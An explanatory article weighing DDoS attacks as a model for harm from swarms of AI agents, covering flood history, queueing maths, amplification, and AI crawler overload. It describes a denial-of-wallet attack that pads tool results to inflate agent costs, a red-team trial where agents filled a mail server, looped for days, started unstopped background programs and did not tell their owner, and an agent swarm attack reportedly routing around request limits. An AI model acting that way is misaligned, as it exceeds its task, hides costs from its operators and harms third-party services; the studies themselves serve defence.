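# Distributed denial-of-service attacks as a model for large-scale harm from AI agents

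## What is being compared, and what a good comparison would have to show

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack is an attempt to make a computer service unusable by exhausting a resource it depends on, such as memory, processing time or network capacity. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack does this from many machines at once. The machines send requests faster than the target can handle them, so legitimate users wait or get no response. The requests are often of the kind the service is meant to answer, and the attacker does not have to break into the target. These attacks first drew wide attention in 1996, and companies now sell protection against them.

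Since 2025 some AI safety researchers have used DDoS attacks as a model for the harm that large numbers of AI agents could do. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that uses tools, such as a web browser, and takes several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. Software is easy to copy, so one operator can run thousands of agents. The comparison is appealing because network engineers have fought floods of traffic for thirty years, and much of that experience should apply if agents do harm in the same way as the machines in a DDoS attack. Otherwise, defenders who rely on the comparison will protect the wrong things.

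### What a flood attacks, and what it leaves alone

*Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006), a memo for the board that oversees the internet's technical design, defines a DoS attack as one or more machines trying to "prevent the victim from doing useful work". The victim can be a server, a network link, a single user, a company or a country. NIST's *denial of service (DoS)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, includes delaying service as well as refusing it. The delay that matters may be milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. Under this definition, an attack that slows a site without taking it offline can still count as denial of service.

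*Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and an information-sharing centre for state governments, describes two advantages of attacking from many machines. Together they can send far more traffic than one machine, and the target has trouble tracing and blocking them all. The machines are often a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that one operator controls. However, Handley and Rescorla point out that a single well-connected machine has often been enough for a denial-of-service attack.

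Here, "flood" means any volume of requests that approaches or exceeds what the receiver can process, whether or not anyone intends harm. A news story can send so many readers to a small website that it stops responding, just as it would under attack. Engineers call this kind of surge a flash crowd.

Security specialists classify harms to computer systems as harms to confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of the security problems of interacting AI agents, gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, integrity means that nobody can alter data without detection, and availability means that legitimate users can reach systems and information when they need them. A DDoS flood attacks availability. It does not copy or alter data, which are normally intact when the traffic stops.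 WaterISAC's *Joint Guide on Responding to DDoS Attacks* (2022), a notice to water utilities about an earlier edition of the CISA guide, describes harm to confidentiality or integrity as unlikely.

Intrusion, unlike a DDoS attack, means gaining access to systems or data without authorisation. An intruder who reads files breaches confidentiality, and one who changes them breaches integrity. The two kinds of attack can occur together. TechTarget, a trade publication, warns that a DDoS attack can be cover for something worse, such as malware, in which case the target faces both a flood and an intrusion. Attackers may also use intrusion to build the botnet that sends the flood. The US Department of Justice stressed in 2000 that attackers had unlawfully entered an unknown number of computers in order to launch their floods from them. The owners of those computers were victims of intrusion and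 the flooded websites were victims of overload, so any comparison with AI agents has to be clear about which victim it means.

### From Panix to Yahoo

On Friday 6 September 1996, Alexis Rosen, co-founder of the New York internet provider Panix, received an automatic message that the company's mail servers were down. About 6,000 customers could not receive email. According to Time's *Panix Attack*, someone was sending Panix 210 messages a second of the one kind its computers had to answer, and the attack continued for weeks.

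The messages were SYN packets, which one computer sends to another to request a connection. A server that receives one sets aside a little memory, replies, and waits for the caller to confirm. At Panix the return addresses were false, so the confirmations never came, and half-open connections took up the places that real customers needed. Eddy's *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations* (2007) reports that the security researchers Bill Cheswick and Steve Bellovin had found the weakness by 1994 and wrote a paragraph about it for their book on firewalls, but then removed it. In 1996 two hacker magazines, *2600* and *Phrack*, printed working attack code. After that, Rosen wrote in *Understanding and Defending Against SYN Attacks*, anyone who could run the program could use it against any site on the net. Once Panix had gone public, dozens of other companies admitted that they had suffered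 similar attacks.

Newspapers reported that Panix was "virtually shut down", according to a summary that Ferguson (1996) passed on to other network engineers in *Cracker Attack Paralyzes Panix*. Freedman (1996), an engineer who was helping with the defence, flatly denied this in *SYN Flooding Attack resulting in "Denial of ISP Service*. Most likely, the attack disrupted Panix severely and repeatedly but did not shut it down. Panix is a good early case of denial of service, but it is unclear whether the attack was distributed. Metzger (1996) reported in *SYN floods* that the packets carried random source addresses, and forged addresses can make one machine look like thousands.

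MIT Technology Review's *The first DDoS attack was 20 years ago* dates the first distributed attack to 22 July 1999, when 114 computers running a malicious program called Trin00 knocked out a machine at the University of Minnesota for two days. Microsoft's *Distributed Denial of Service Attacks* gives a larger figure of more than 1,000 systems taking part at different times. It also calls the flooding programs "agents", which can now be confused with AI agents. The flooding programs waited for a remote command and carried it out. They had no goal of their own and could not choose another route if the first one failed.

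DDoS attacks became a matter for politicians in February 2000. Yahoo, then the most popular portal on the web, went down for about three hours on Monday the 7th. Buy.com, eBay, Amazon and CNN were hit the next day. IT World Canada's *Attacks bring down several big sites* followed that day almost hour by hour. Buy.com, which had gone public only hours before, received 800 megabits of traffic a second, eight times its capacity. CNN usually scored above 95 per cent with a firm that measured website performance, but its score fell to 18 per cent in the late afternoon and to zero an hour later. At eBay, the flood reached only the servers that held fixed pages such as the home page. Bidding and searching still worked on other machines, but most users could reach them only through the home page, so for a while hardly anyone could take part in an auction.

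Senator Burns of Montana explained the attacks to the Senate Commerce Committee by comparing them to an overwhelmed telephone system. In April the Canadian police arrested a 15-year-old known as "Mafiaboy". The Washington Times (2000) reported that the police charged him over the attack on CNN and regarded him as the principal suspect in the others.

### Who compares AI agents to a flood

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the comparison, in one paragraph of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Under the heading "Swarm Attacks", they argue that DDoS attacks foreshadow what groups of AI agents could do. A swarm here means many AI agents that share information or act on the same target. A DDoS attack pools the resources of many weak machines, and so defeats a defender who had prepared for the bandwidth of one strong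 machine. Similarly, many small agents could divide a task and combine the results, which would undermine the common assumption that an agent with restricted abilities is safe.

Hammond and colleagues also expect AI agents to go beyond botnets. Human coordination or fixed strategies limit the speed and adaptability of today's botnets, whereas AI agents might change tactics during an attack and look for new weak points together. They write only that agents "may amplify" such attacks. This caution is warranted because their paragraph relies on DDoS statistics and cases like "brigading", where groups of accounts gang up to vote down harmless posts on social media, and reports no experiment with a swarm of AI agents.

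One of their examples, the inference attack, stretches the comparison a good deal. Several agents each ask for information they are allowed to see, and the pooled answers reveal something that none of them had permission to know. As in a DDoS attack, requests that are harmless individually cause harm together. But the victim loses a secret while its service keeps running, and they don't mention this shift from availability to confidentiality.

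*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* repeats the comparison in stronger terms, saying that armies of weak machines can overwhelm targets in ways that a single well-resourced agent "could never achieve". This is too strong for DoS attacks, given the lone well-connected attackers in Handley and Rescorla's memo. The survey also isn't independent support for the comparison, since it adapts several of its case studies from Hammond and colleagues. But it adds its own argument that swarms need not begin with an attacker. A coordinating agent with a legitimate but badly specified goal might direct other agents into work that overloads a shared system, and the result would be hard to classify as an attack or an accident.

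Other writers stress how agents differ from older automated campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), which is about propaganda, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memory, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt in real time, need very little human oversight and work across platforms. Older propaganda campaigns relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. The definition does not include sheer volume, which is the defining feature of a denial-of-service flood.

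The comparison can be checked against a large real case from 2026, in which about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Security companies disagreed about what kind of event it was. Malwarebytes' *The AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a warning* (2026) treats it as AI-assisted intrusion, with stolen credentials and movement from one system to the next. Security Arsenal's *AI Agent Swarm Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) rejects the likeness to a conventional botnet, arguing that a script fails when it meets an obstacle such as a limit on requests, while an agent looks for a way around it. Yet in another post on the same incident, Security Arsenal offers customers rules for detecting "inbound traffic floods". These vendor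 blogs carry little weight as evidence, but they illustrate how easily writers who use the word "swarm" can confuse a break-in with an overload.

### Five claims inside the comparison

The claim that AI agents are like a DDoS attack is too vague to be true or false. It combines at least five claims, any of which could be true while the others are false, and different defences depend on different claims. For example, capping the number of requests is little use if a single request can do the damage, and arresting a ringleader is possible only if someone is directing the agents.

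1. Acts that are harmless singly do harm in sum. One half-open connection costs a server next to nothing, and Panix's trouble lay in the total. For AI agents, good evidence would be a case in which a reviewer who looked at each agent's actions separately would have approved them all, and the combined effect still put something out of use, whether a server or a public office that could no longer get through its post. If the harm traces back to one act that was already wrong, such as the theft of a password, the case counts against the claim.

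2. The harm grows with the number of sources. CISA's guide treats extra volume as the main advantage of the distributed attack. To show the same for agents, one would need to know how much harm ten of them do, how much a thousand do, and whether there is a threshold somewhere between. One would also have to separate numbers from skills. Hammond and colleagues themselves describe "heterogeneous attacks", which work by combining different abilities. In an experiment they cite, a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them produced vulnerable code in 43 per cent of attempts when paired, against less than 3 per cent for either alone. That took two models.

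3. Harmful requests look like ordinary ones. Handley and Rescorla hold that in principle nobody can tell a sufficiently subtle DoS attack from a flash crowd. They add that subtle attacks usually cost more to launch, and many real ones have been crude. The code in *Phrack* put the same false return address on every packet, which, as Eddy notes, made the packets easier to pick out and filter. With agents, the thing to find out is what a defender could have recognised at the time, from a single request or from the whole stream, without knowing how the story ended.

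4. Someone directs the sources. A botnet has an operator who picks the target, and the hijacked machines obey; in February 2000 they formed what The Canadian Encyclopedia's *sabotage of top web sites* calls an "unwitting army". Overload without any such person is common too, and Handley and Rescorla list failed links and misconfigured bots among its causes. For a group of agents the evidence has to settle who chose the target, and whether removing that person or program would have stopped the rest.

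5. Defence works best when it is shared. Panix could strengthen its own machines, but it could not see where the packets entered the wider network. Only the large carriers could, and Freedman (1996), in *SYN floods*, reported that MCI was very cooperative while Sprint, whose customer Panix was, said it had neither the time nor the energy. Five days into the attack Rosen (1996), in *SYN floods continue*, wrote that he had heard of no reasonable long-term remedy except filtering by the providers. Sprint did come round, though the later attacks were too short to trace, according to a message from Freedman quoted in Rosen's *SYN attack makes NandO Times as well* (1996). Panix survived all the same, with engineers from outside the company helping to harden its machines late into the night. A fair test for agents would compare what a target can do alone with what it gains when networks, platforms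 and AI developers act together.

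## How many small requests overload a service

A service goes down when incoming requests use up any one of the resources it needs, even if it has plenty of the others. Floods of requests most often exhaust bandwidth (the amount of data a network link can carry each second), connection state (the memory a server uses to track who is connecting to it) or computation (the processor time needed to answer requests).

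### Bandwidth, connection state and computation

A UDP flood uses up the target's bandwidth. UDP is a way of sending data over the internet without arranging a connection first, so an attacker can keep transmitting without waiting for a reply. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026), a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, says that attackers send large numbers of UDP packets to the target, which has to check whether any of its programs is waiting for each packet and then respond. The checking takes some processor time, but often the link fills up first. If 3 gigabits a second arrive at a link that can carry 1, the router in front of it has to discard about two packets in three, including packets from customers. The server may be nearly idle, and a faster one would not help because the packets are lost before they reach it.

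A SYN flood, the kind of attack that hit Panix in 1996, uses up a server's connection state by filling it with half-open connections. It takes very little traffic. If a server has room for 1,000 half-open connections and drops each one after 50 seconds, an attacker can keep it full with 20 packets a second. At 40 bytes a packet, that is less than a kilobyte a second, too little for anyone watching the bandwidth to notice. Many servers now use SYN cookies, which let them store nothing until the client confirms the connection.

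An HTTP flood uses up a server's processor time with requests sent over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request web pages. A request may be only a few hundred bytes long, but the server may have to search a database and assemble a page to answer it. If one search takes a tenth of a second of processor time, ten searches a second keep a processor fully busy. The attacker has to complete a connection before sending a request, so they cannot easily use a false return address, but each request can look just like a customer's.

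AI agents mostly use other people's systems through web pages and programming interfaces, so an overload they cause will usually resemble an HTTP flood. In such a flood, the requests come from real IP addresses over completed connections, and they are the kind the service is built to answer.

A service can also fail because something it depends on fails. The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into the numeric address that computers use. In a DNS flood, a botnet sends more queries than the victim's DNS servers can answer, so visitors can no longer find the website even though it is still running. Cloudflare (2026) reported that DNS floods made up 40.0 per cent of network-layer attacks in the second quarter of that year, up from 25.7 per cent in the first. Cloudflare uses "network-layer" for floods other than HTTP floods.

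### Why the last few requests do most of the damage

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why services tend to fail suddenly. Its simplest model has one server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests come at random moments, independently of each other, and the time it takes to handle one varies randomly around an average. As long as the arrival rate is below capacity, the mean time that a request spends in the system, waiting included, is:

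mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

Both rates are in requests per second, and the result is in seconds.

If a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 50, the mean time per request is 1/(100 − 50), or 0.02 seconds. At 95 requests a second, it is 1/5, or 0.2 seconds, which is ten times as long for less than twice the load. At 99, it is a full second. At 100, the formula would divide by zero, and there is no stable average because the queue grows without limit.

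The delay occurs because requests arrive in clumps. At 95 requests a second, the server has enough time on average to handle them all, but it cannot save the idle time between clumps for later. As the load approaches capacity, there is less idle time to clear the backlog from one clump before the next arrives.

Now suppose the server's ordinary users send 50 requests a second, and 5,000 AI agents start using it too. Each agent makes one request every 100 seconds, which is slower than a person clicking through a website. Together the agents add 50 requests a second, which brings the total to 100, and the service fails. The table shows what happens if a defender removes some of the agents' requests before they reach the server.

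| Share of agents' requests removed | Requests reaching the server, per second | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | grows without limit |
| 10% | 95 | 0.2 seconds |
| 50% | 75 | 0.04 seconds |
| 90% | 55 | 0.022 seconds |
| All | 50 | 0.02 seconds |

Removing 90 per cent of the agents' requests restores nearly normal service, so a filter that misses one agent in ten is almost as good as a perfect one, at least against a flood of this size. The same filter would fail against 50,000 such agents, because the tenth it missed would again add 50 requests a second. The defender would have to remove 99 per cent to get back to 0.022 seconds.

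The table, read from the bottom up, also bears on the claim that harm grows with the number of sources. The first 2,500 agents add 0.02 seconds to the mean time, which no user would notice. The next 2,000 bring it to 0.2 seconds, and the last 500 put the service out of use. So harm grows with the number of agents, but very unevenly, and the threshold depends on the target's spare capacity. A trial with even a thousand agents would give no warning of that threshold.

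The queue depends on the total request rate, not the number of senders, so one machine sending 50 requests a second would do the same damage as the 5,000 agents. The single machine would be easier to stop, however. A limit of one request a second per sender would cut its traffic by 98 per cent but would not affect the agents' traffic.

Real services are more complicated than this model. They have many processors, keep ready-made copies of popular pages, and turn requests away when the queue gets too long. Users who get no answer tend to reload the page, which adds requests when the service is already overloaded. The exact numbers will therefore differ, but many systems show the same general pattern of little delay at moderate load and a steep rise near capacity.

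### How large floods are now

Most public figures on DDoS attacks come from companies that sell mitigation, which keeps a service usable during a flood. Cloudflare, one of these companies, has a commercial reason to present attacks as frequent, large and too fast for customers to handle themselves. It also counts the attacks it stopped, so its figures measure what attackers sent rather than how many services went down.

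The largest attack Cloudflare has reported reached 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) a second, according to its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack took place in November 2025, lasted 35 seconds, and came from a botnet known as Aisuru/Kimwolf. The record appears to stand, since Cloudflare's reports on 2026, through the end of September, mention nothing larger. The attack was about 39,000 times the size of the flood that hit Buy.com in February 2000.

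Yoachimik and Pacheco estimate in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* that Aisuru consists of one to four million infected machines. If all of them took part, even the record attack required each to send only 8 to 31 megabits a second, which many home connections can manage.

Attacks of more than 1 terabit a second are no longer rare. Cloudflare stopped 935 of them in the first half of 2026, including 805 in the second quarter. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets may be the reason, though it dates that action to early 2026 and the attacks peaked in the second quarter.

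Attacks this large are still rare, about one in 25,000 of the 23.2 million network-layer attacks that Cloudflare counted in the first half of the year. Of those 23.2 million, 96.62 per cent stayed under 500 megabits a second and 90.60 per cent ended in under ten minutes. In the third quarter, 98 per cent of attacks stayed under 1 gigabit a second and 96 per cent ended within ten minutes.

"Small" here means small for Cloudflare, which has 500 terabits a second of network capacity. Its rule of thumb is that 100 megabits a second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and 100 gigabits a second can knock most unprotected data centres offline. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in saying that most website owners could not withstand a typical attack without help, but the arithmetic of link capacity supports the claim.

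Cloudflare warns that the disruption from a brief attack may also take hours or days to resolve fully, as connections time out and traffic takes wrong routes. The queue of waiting requests causes some of the delay. If 150 requests a second arrive for one minute at a server that can handle 100, 3,000 requests are waiting when the burst ends. With ordinary traffic back at 50 a second, the server needs another minute to clear them.

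The number of attacks is harder to establish. ITdaily's *Cloudflare records 31.4 Tbps attack record in quarterly report* reports that Cloudflare counted 11.4 million network-layer attacks in 2024 and 34.4 million in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the company counted 18.2 million, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. But Gibson's *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that Netscout, another company that sells protection, recorded just over 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026, well under half of Cloudflare's figure for the same six months. The two companies monitor different networks, and a count also depends on whether several bursts against one target are treated as one attack or several.

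Sources disagree even on the direction of the trend in DDoS attacks. In September, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* that attacks might be getting fewer but more intense. The following month, Cloudflare subtitled its report on July to September "More swarms, fewer giants", using "swarms" to mean large numbers of small attacks, not groups of AI agents. Anyone arguing from a trend in DDoS attacks should first check which source it comes from.

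### Small queries, large answers

An attacker with little bandwidth can get other people's servers to send most of the traffic. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a short query to a public server and forges the return address so the query appears to come from the victim. The server then sends its much longer answer to the victim. The attacker does not need to break into the server, because it answers queries from anyone. Amplification is the ratio of the work or traffic a request causes to the work or traffic needed to send it.

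*Amplification Hell* (Rossow, 2017), a 2014 conference paper, examined 14 protocols that attackers could misuse in this way. For each protocol, Rossow divided the bytes the server sends to the victim by the bytes the attacker sends to the server. The ratios ranged from 3.8 to 4,670. At the highest ratio, attackers need only about 0.02 per cent of the bandwidth that hits the victim.

A CISA table, with figures supplied by Rossow, gives a factor of 28 to 54 for DNS. A short DNS query can request all the records about a domain, and the reply may run to several kilobytes. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks, has a factor of 556.9 in the same table; Rossow's 4,670 is the worst case for NTP. The factor is high because a server that receives a command called monlist replies with the last 600 addresses that sent it requests (Krzyzanowski, 2024). Krzyzanowski's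 lecture notes also list memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, with a factor of up to 51,200.

The amplification factor determines how much bandwidth attackers need of their own. In March 2013, attackers used open DNS servers to send 300 gigabits a second at Spamhaus, an organisation that fights spam. At a factor of 28 to 54, they needed between 5.6 and 10.7 gigabits a second of their own. With NTP servers at the worst-case factor, about 64 megabits a second would have been enough, which is less than many households have today.

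Attackers also had plenty of servers to misuse. Rossow estimated from a scan of a random sample of internet addresses that 7.8 million DNS servers and 1.5 million NTP servers would answer requests from anyone. An attacker could find 100,000 of either kind in less than four minutes.

Attackers switch protocols quickly. Cloudflare reports that floods using CLDAP, a protocol for looking up entries in company directories, grew by 580 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026. By the third quarter they had fallen to 0.05 per cent of network-layer attacks, while DNS amplification had more than tripled, to 3.43 per cent. Cloudflare's numbers do not support very well its claim that the "center of gravity" moved from botnet floods to reflection and amplification in the first half of the year. The largest category was DNS floods, which by Cloudflare's own definition come straight from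 a botnet, without reflection.

### AI agents as amplifiers

An AI agent can also turn a short message into a lot of work. One request may lead it to call a language model dozens of times, start programs and save files. In a reflection attack, a bystander's server amplifies the traffic and sends it to somebody else, but when an agent does needless work, the main victim is the person who runs the agent and pays for it.

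Security researchers call this kind of attack "denial of wallet". The attacker cheaply triggers the use of resources the victim has to pay for. The term comes from cloud computing, where customers pay for what they use. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI agents that use outside tools.

Their attack exploits how agents keep earlier results. Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. When an agent uses a tool, such as a document search, the software running the agent often adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again at the next step, so the user pays for the same text repeatedly. An attacker who controls the search service can pad each result with useless text and hint that there is more on the next page.

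If the opening prompt has P tokens, each tool result has T tokens, and the agent calls the model N times, the total input is:

N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

If each call resends the prompt and all earlier results, a 500-token prompt and 1,000-token results add up to 50,000 input tokens over ten calls and 200,000 over twenty. Doubling the number of calls quadruples the total input. Non-malicious tools cause the same growth, so an attacker only has to make the results longer and keep the agent making calls.

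In a small test with a model listed as GPT-5.5, Zhang and colleagues added 400 useless tokens to document search results. When only the first result in a session was padded, each of the three later calls carried about 400 extra tokens. When every result was padded, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The agent still completed its task every time, so a user who looked only at the answers would not have noticed the padding.

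The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues had 243 runs on six families of mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme run, the total input over the whole session was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This figure isn't comparable to Rossow's 4,670 for NTP, which is the ratio of the traffic at the victim to the traffic the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues compared the victim's total input with that of its own first call, and did not measure the resources the attacker used.

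Zhang and colleagues could work out a price for 69 attack sessions, which cost $0.82 on average and $3.404 at most. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025, so the highest attack cost was 136 times as much, though the harmless sessions had a different task. In a like-for-like comparison with the number of steps held at four, two kinds of attack raised the cost by only 19 to 31 per cent, and a third barely raised it. Most of the extra cost therefore depends on keeping the agent running for many steps. At the average price, an attacker would need about 12,000 sessions to cost a company $10,000, so denial of wallet is a serious threat mainly to those who run agents in large numbers or without a spending limit.

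The attack is also less like a DDoS attack than its name suggests. The attacker has to control a tool the victim already trusts, which will often mean breaking into someone's service first. The harm then comes from a tampered tool rather than from the combined effect of many individually harmless requests.

Limits on the victim's side work well. Zhang and colleagues tested a combination of limits on input length, input growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls and total spending. Together, these stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed, under strict, moderate and relaxed settings. But a fixed limit on consecutive tool calls also cut off all 60 of the long, legitimate tasks they tried, until they changed the rule to account for how fast the input was growing. With a spending limit, the agent stops working once the attacker has used up the budget, so the victim loses the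 service instead of the money. Few developers have built in such limits. When Zhang and colleagues audited the code of 95 public projects that connect agents to tools, only 17 had any of the four, and one had a spending limit.

Attackers can also make an agent fill up storage. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run programs. In Case Study 5, a researcher who did not own the agents asked two of them to remember all of their conversations. Each agent created a file on the researcher that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent ten or more emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working. The agents had not told their owner about the growing storage burden.

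This case is weak evidence of amplification, even though it took only ten emails. The researcher sent about 100 megabytes, and the mail server received about the same amount. Anyone could have done this to a small mailbox before there were AI agents. Only the memory files depended on the agents, and Shapira and colleagues do not report how large these became. They also do not explain which limit the mail server hit. Each agent had 20 gigabytes of disk space, two hundred times the size of the emails.

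Case Study 4 in the same paper is a better example of a short message that causes a lot of work. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 30 cents at $5 per million tokens. In another attempt, a request to monitor one file led an agent to start two background programs with no instruction to stop. Such a program has no upper limit on its amplification, although each step takes very little computation.

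The idea for this experiment came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

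## Overload that nobody intended, from faulty routers to AI crawlers

Too much traffic can overload a server whether or not anyone intends harm. In 2003, a software error caused some home routers to send a university hundreds of thousands of packets a second, and the flood lasted for months. More recently, programs that collect text and images for AI companies have slowed websites they copy from or knocked them offline.

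### Netgear's routers and the University of Wisconsin

At about 8 a.m. on 14 May 2003, traffic into the University of Wisconsin–Madison began to climb far above its usual peak of 40,000 packets a second. By 9:40 it was causing trouble for some of the older routers on campus. By 11 a.m. the engineers knew that the packets were going to the university's public time server, which other computers use to set their clocks. They assumed it was a denial-of-service attack with forged return addresses. Every packet had the same source port (a number that identifies the sending program), so they blocked those packets at their internet provider, let other requests through, and waited for the attacker to lose interest. Dave Plonka, who worked on the university's network, describes the incident in *Flawed Routers Flood University of Wisconsin Internet Time Server* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2003).

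A month later, the flood had grown to more than 250,000 packets a second. Plonka let a small number through to examine them. The packets were well-formed requests for the time, the return addresses seemed genuine, and many senders repeated their request about once a second, far more often than is needed to keep any clock accurate. He asked staff at two other universities to investigate one sender each. Both found a Netgear router, a box that connects a home to the internet.

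Netgear's programmers had written the numeric address of Wisconsin's time server into the router's software, where owners could not easily change it. If the router got no answer, it sent another request every second until it got one. After an answer, it waited between a minute and 24 hours, depending on the model, before sending the next one.

Blocking the traffic made it worse because routers that got no answer kept retrying. Netgear had made 707,147 of these routers. If 700,000 of them got answers and checked the time every ten minutes, they would send a total of about 1,200 packets a second, but if none got an answer, they would send 700,000 a second. So the university went back to answering the requests, which stopped most of the routers from retrying. Hundreds continued to flood because the replies never reached them, and one burst in August 2003 grew to about 100,000 packets a second.

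Netgear was slow to respond. Plonka wrote to its support address on 16 June and heard nothing for days. He then telephoned headquarters, guessed the executives' email addresses and warned them that he had a write-up ready to publish. The director of support called on 19 June, but the support desk took 23 days to answer the original message. Netgear wrote corrected software, but neither side expected many owners to install it, since their routers seemed to work well. Plonka guessed that half of the routers would still be in use five years later.

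Other products had similar faults. *The Rising Tide*, a paper on denial of service caused by defective design, describes how a clock-setting program called Tardis overwhelmed a web server at Trinity College Dublin in October 2002 with about 420 requests a second. The server's operators substantially reduced the requests by giving out the wrong time. In Australia, about 85,000 routers of another brand sent requests to a national research agency's time server twice a minute whenever they got no response.

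### Retry storms and flash crowds

The Netgear flood was partly a retry storm, in which failed requests are repeated and add to the load that made them fail. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 50. Each user's program waits one second for an answer, then sends the request again, up to three more times. If the server stops for a minute, every attempt fails, and 50 requests a second become 200. When the server restarts, it first works through old requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so the programs keep retrying and the server still receives twice what it can handle. A service that normally uses half its capacity can therefore stay down long after the original fault is gone, until somebody reduces the traffic.

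*When firmware attacks! (DDoS by D-Link)*, a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper about a later, similar case, describes this effect among the Netgear routers. After a network outage, congestion could be so heavy that answers got lost, and it would continue for hours. Well-written programs avoid this by waiting longer after each failure. An AI agent that gets an error may also try again, or look for the same information on another page of the site, so a defender who blocks agents cannot assume that the requests will stop.

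Overload can also happen without any fault, when many ordinary visitors arrive at once in a flash crowd. Plonka's report caused a small one when the technology site Slashdot linked to it, and the web server handled 30 requests a second for a while. A much larger crowd came to Wikipedia when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which was manageable. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled the normal network traffic. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

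Mueller and colleagues, who work for the Wikimedia Foundation, say its network should have coped. They blame crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, often to collect material for AI models. Largely because of crawlers, the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, leaving less room for surges. This explanation is plausible, because a crowd that adds 40 requests a second to a server that can handle 100 does little harm if the load was 50 before, but brings the server down if crawlers had already raised it to 65. However, Mueller and colleagues do not estimate whether the connections would have filled up without the crawlers.

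### Crawlers at open-source projects

Complaints about AI crawlers multiplied in early 2025, especially from open-source software projects, which publish their code and often run their own servers on small budgets. Ars Technica's *Open source devs say AI crawlers dominate traffic* (2025) reports that the software developer Xe Iaso could not keep a code server stable under traffic from Amazon's crawler and eventually wrote a program called Anubis. It makes each visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it gets a page.

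*Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) describes dozens of brief outages a week at SourceHut, the code-hosting company DeVault founded. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home connections, and no address made more than one request in any period he tried to measure. Limiting requests per sender is useless against such traffic. The outages are also a very clear example of how individually harmless acts can add up to harm. But DeVault's figures come from an angry blog post without logs, and he inferred that the senders were AI companies.

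LibreNews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (2025) collected many similar complaints. The KDE project temporarily lost access to its code server, and an administrator blamed crawlers from Chinese AI companies. A Fedora administrator blocked all traffic from Brazil to get services working again. In July 2024, Kyle Wiens, the head of the repair site iFixit, complained that Anthropic's crawler had hit his site a million times in a day. That averages about 12 requests a second, and whether that overloads a site depends on how much work each request takes.

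Other projects published measurements, though most of these are of traffic or cost rather than outages:

- Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, blocked AI crawlers and saw its traffic fall from 800 to 200 gigabytes a day, saving about $1,500 a month. This is good evidence because it compares traffic before and after one change.
- GNOME counted 84,056 requests in about two and a half hours, of which 2,690, or 3.2 per cent, passed Anubis's puzzle. The count is exact, but the common conclusion that 97 per cent of the traffic was bots is less certain, since a person who gave up waiting would also have failed. Some phone users reported waits of up to two minutes.
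- Dennis Schubert, who looks after servers for the social network Diaspora, attributed 70 per cent of requests to AI companies. He relied on the names that crawlers gave for themselves, which anyone can fake.
- At Wikimedia, bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, so the foundation keeps copies in data centres near them. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centre. Per page view, a bot was about three and a half times as likely as a person to cause one of these expensive requests.

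The most detailed figures come from git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's code. Konstantin Ryabitsev, one of its administrators, published them in 2026. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports that 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores do nothing but turn commits (recorded changes to the code) into web pages for scrapers (crawlers that copy a site's content). That is more processing power than all legitimate use of the site takes, according to a summary by Ryabitsev quoted in Willison (2026).

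Ryabitsev's numbers are consistent with each other. Producing pages for all 1.48 million commits in the main Linux repository takes 280 hours of processor time, or about 0.7 seconds a page. Borisov's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* reports 6 million requests a day for such pages, of which Anubis stops about two-thirds. At 0.7 seconds each, the remaining 2 million would keep about 16 cores busy. This consistency makes a large error less likely, but it isn't an independent check, since Ryabitsev may have calculated one figure from another.

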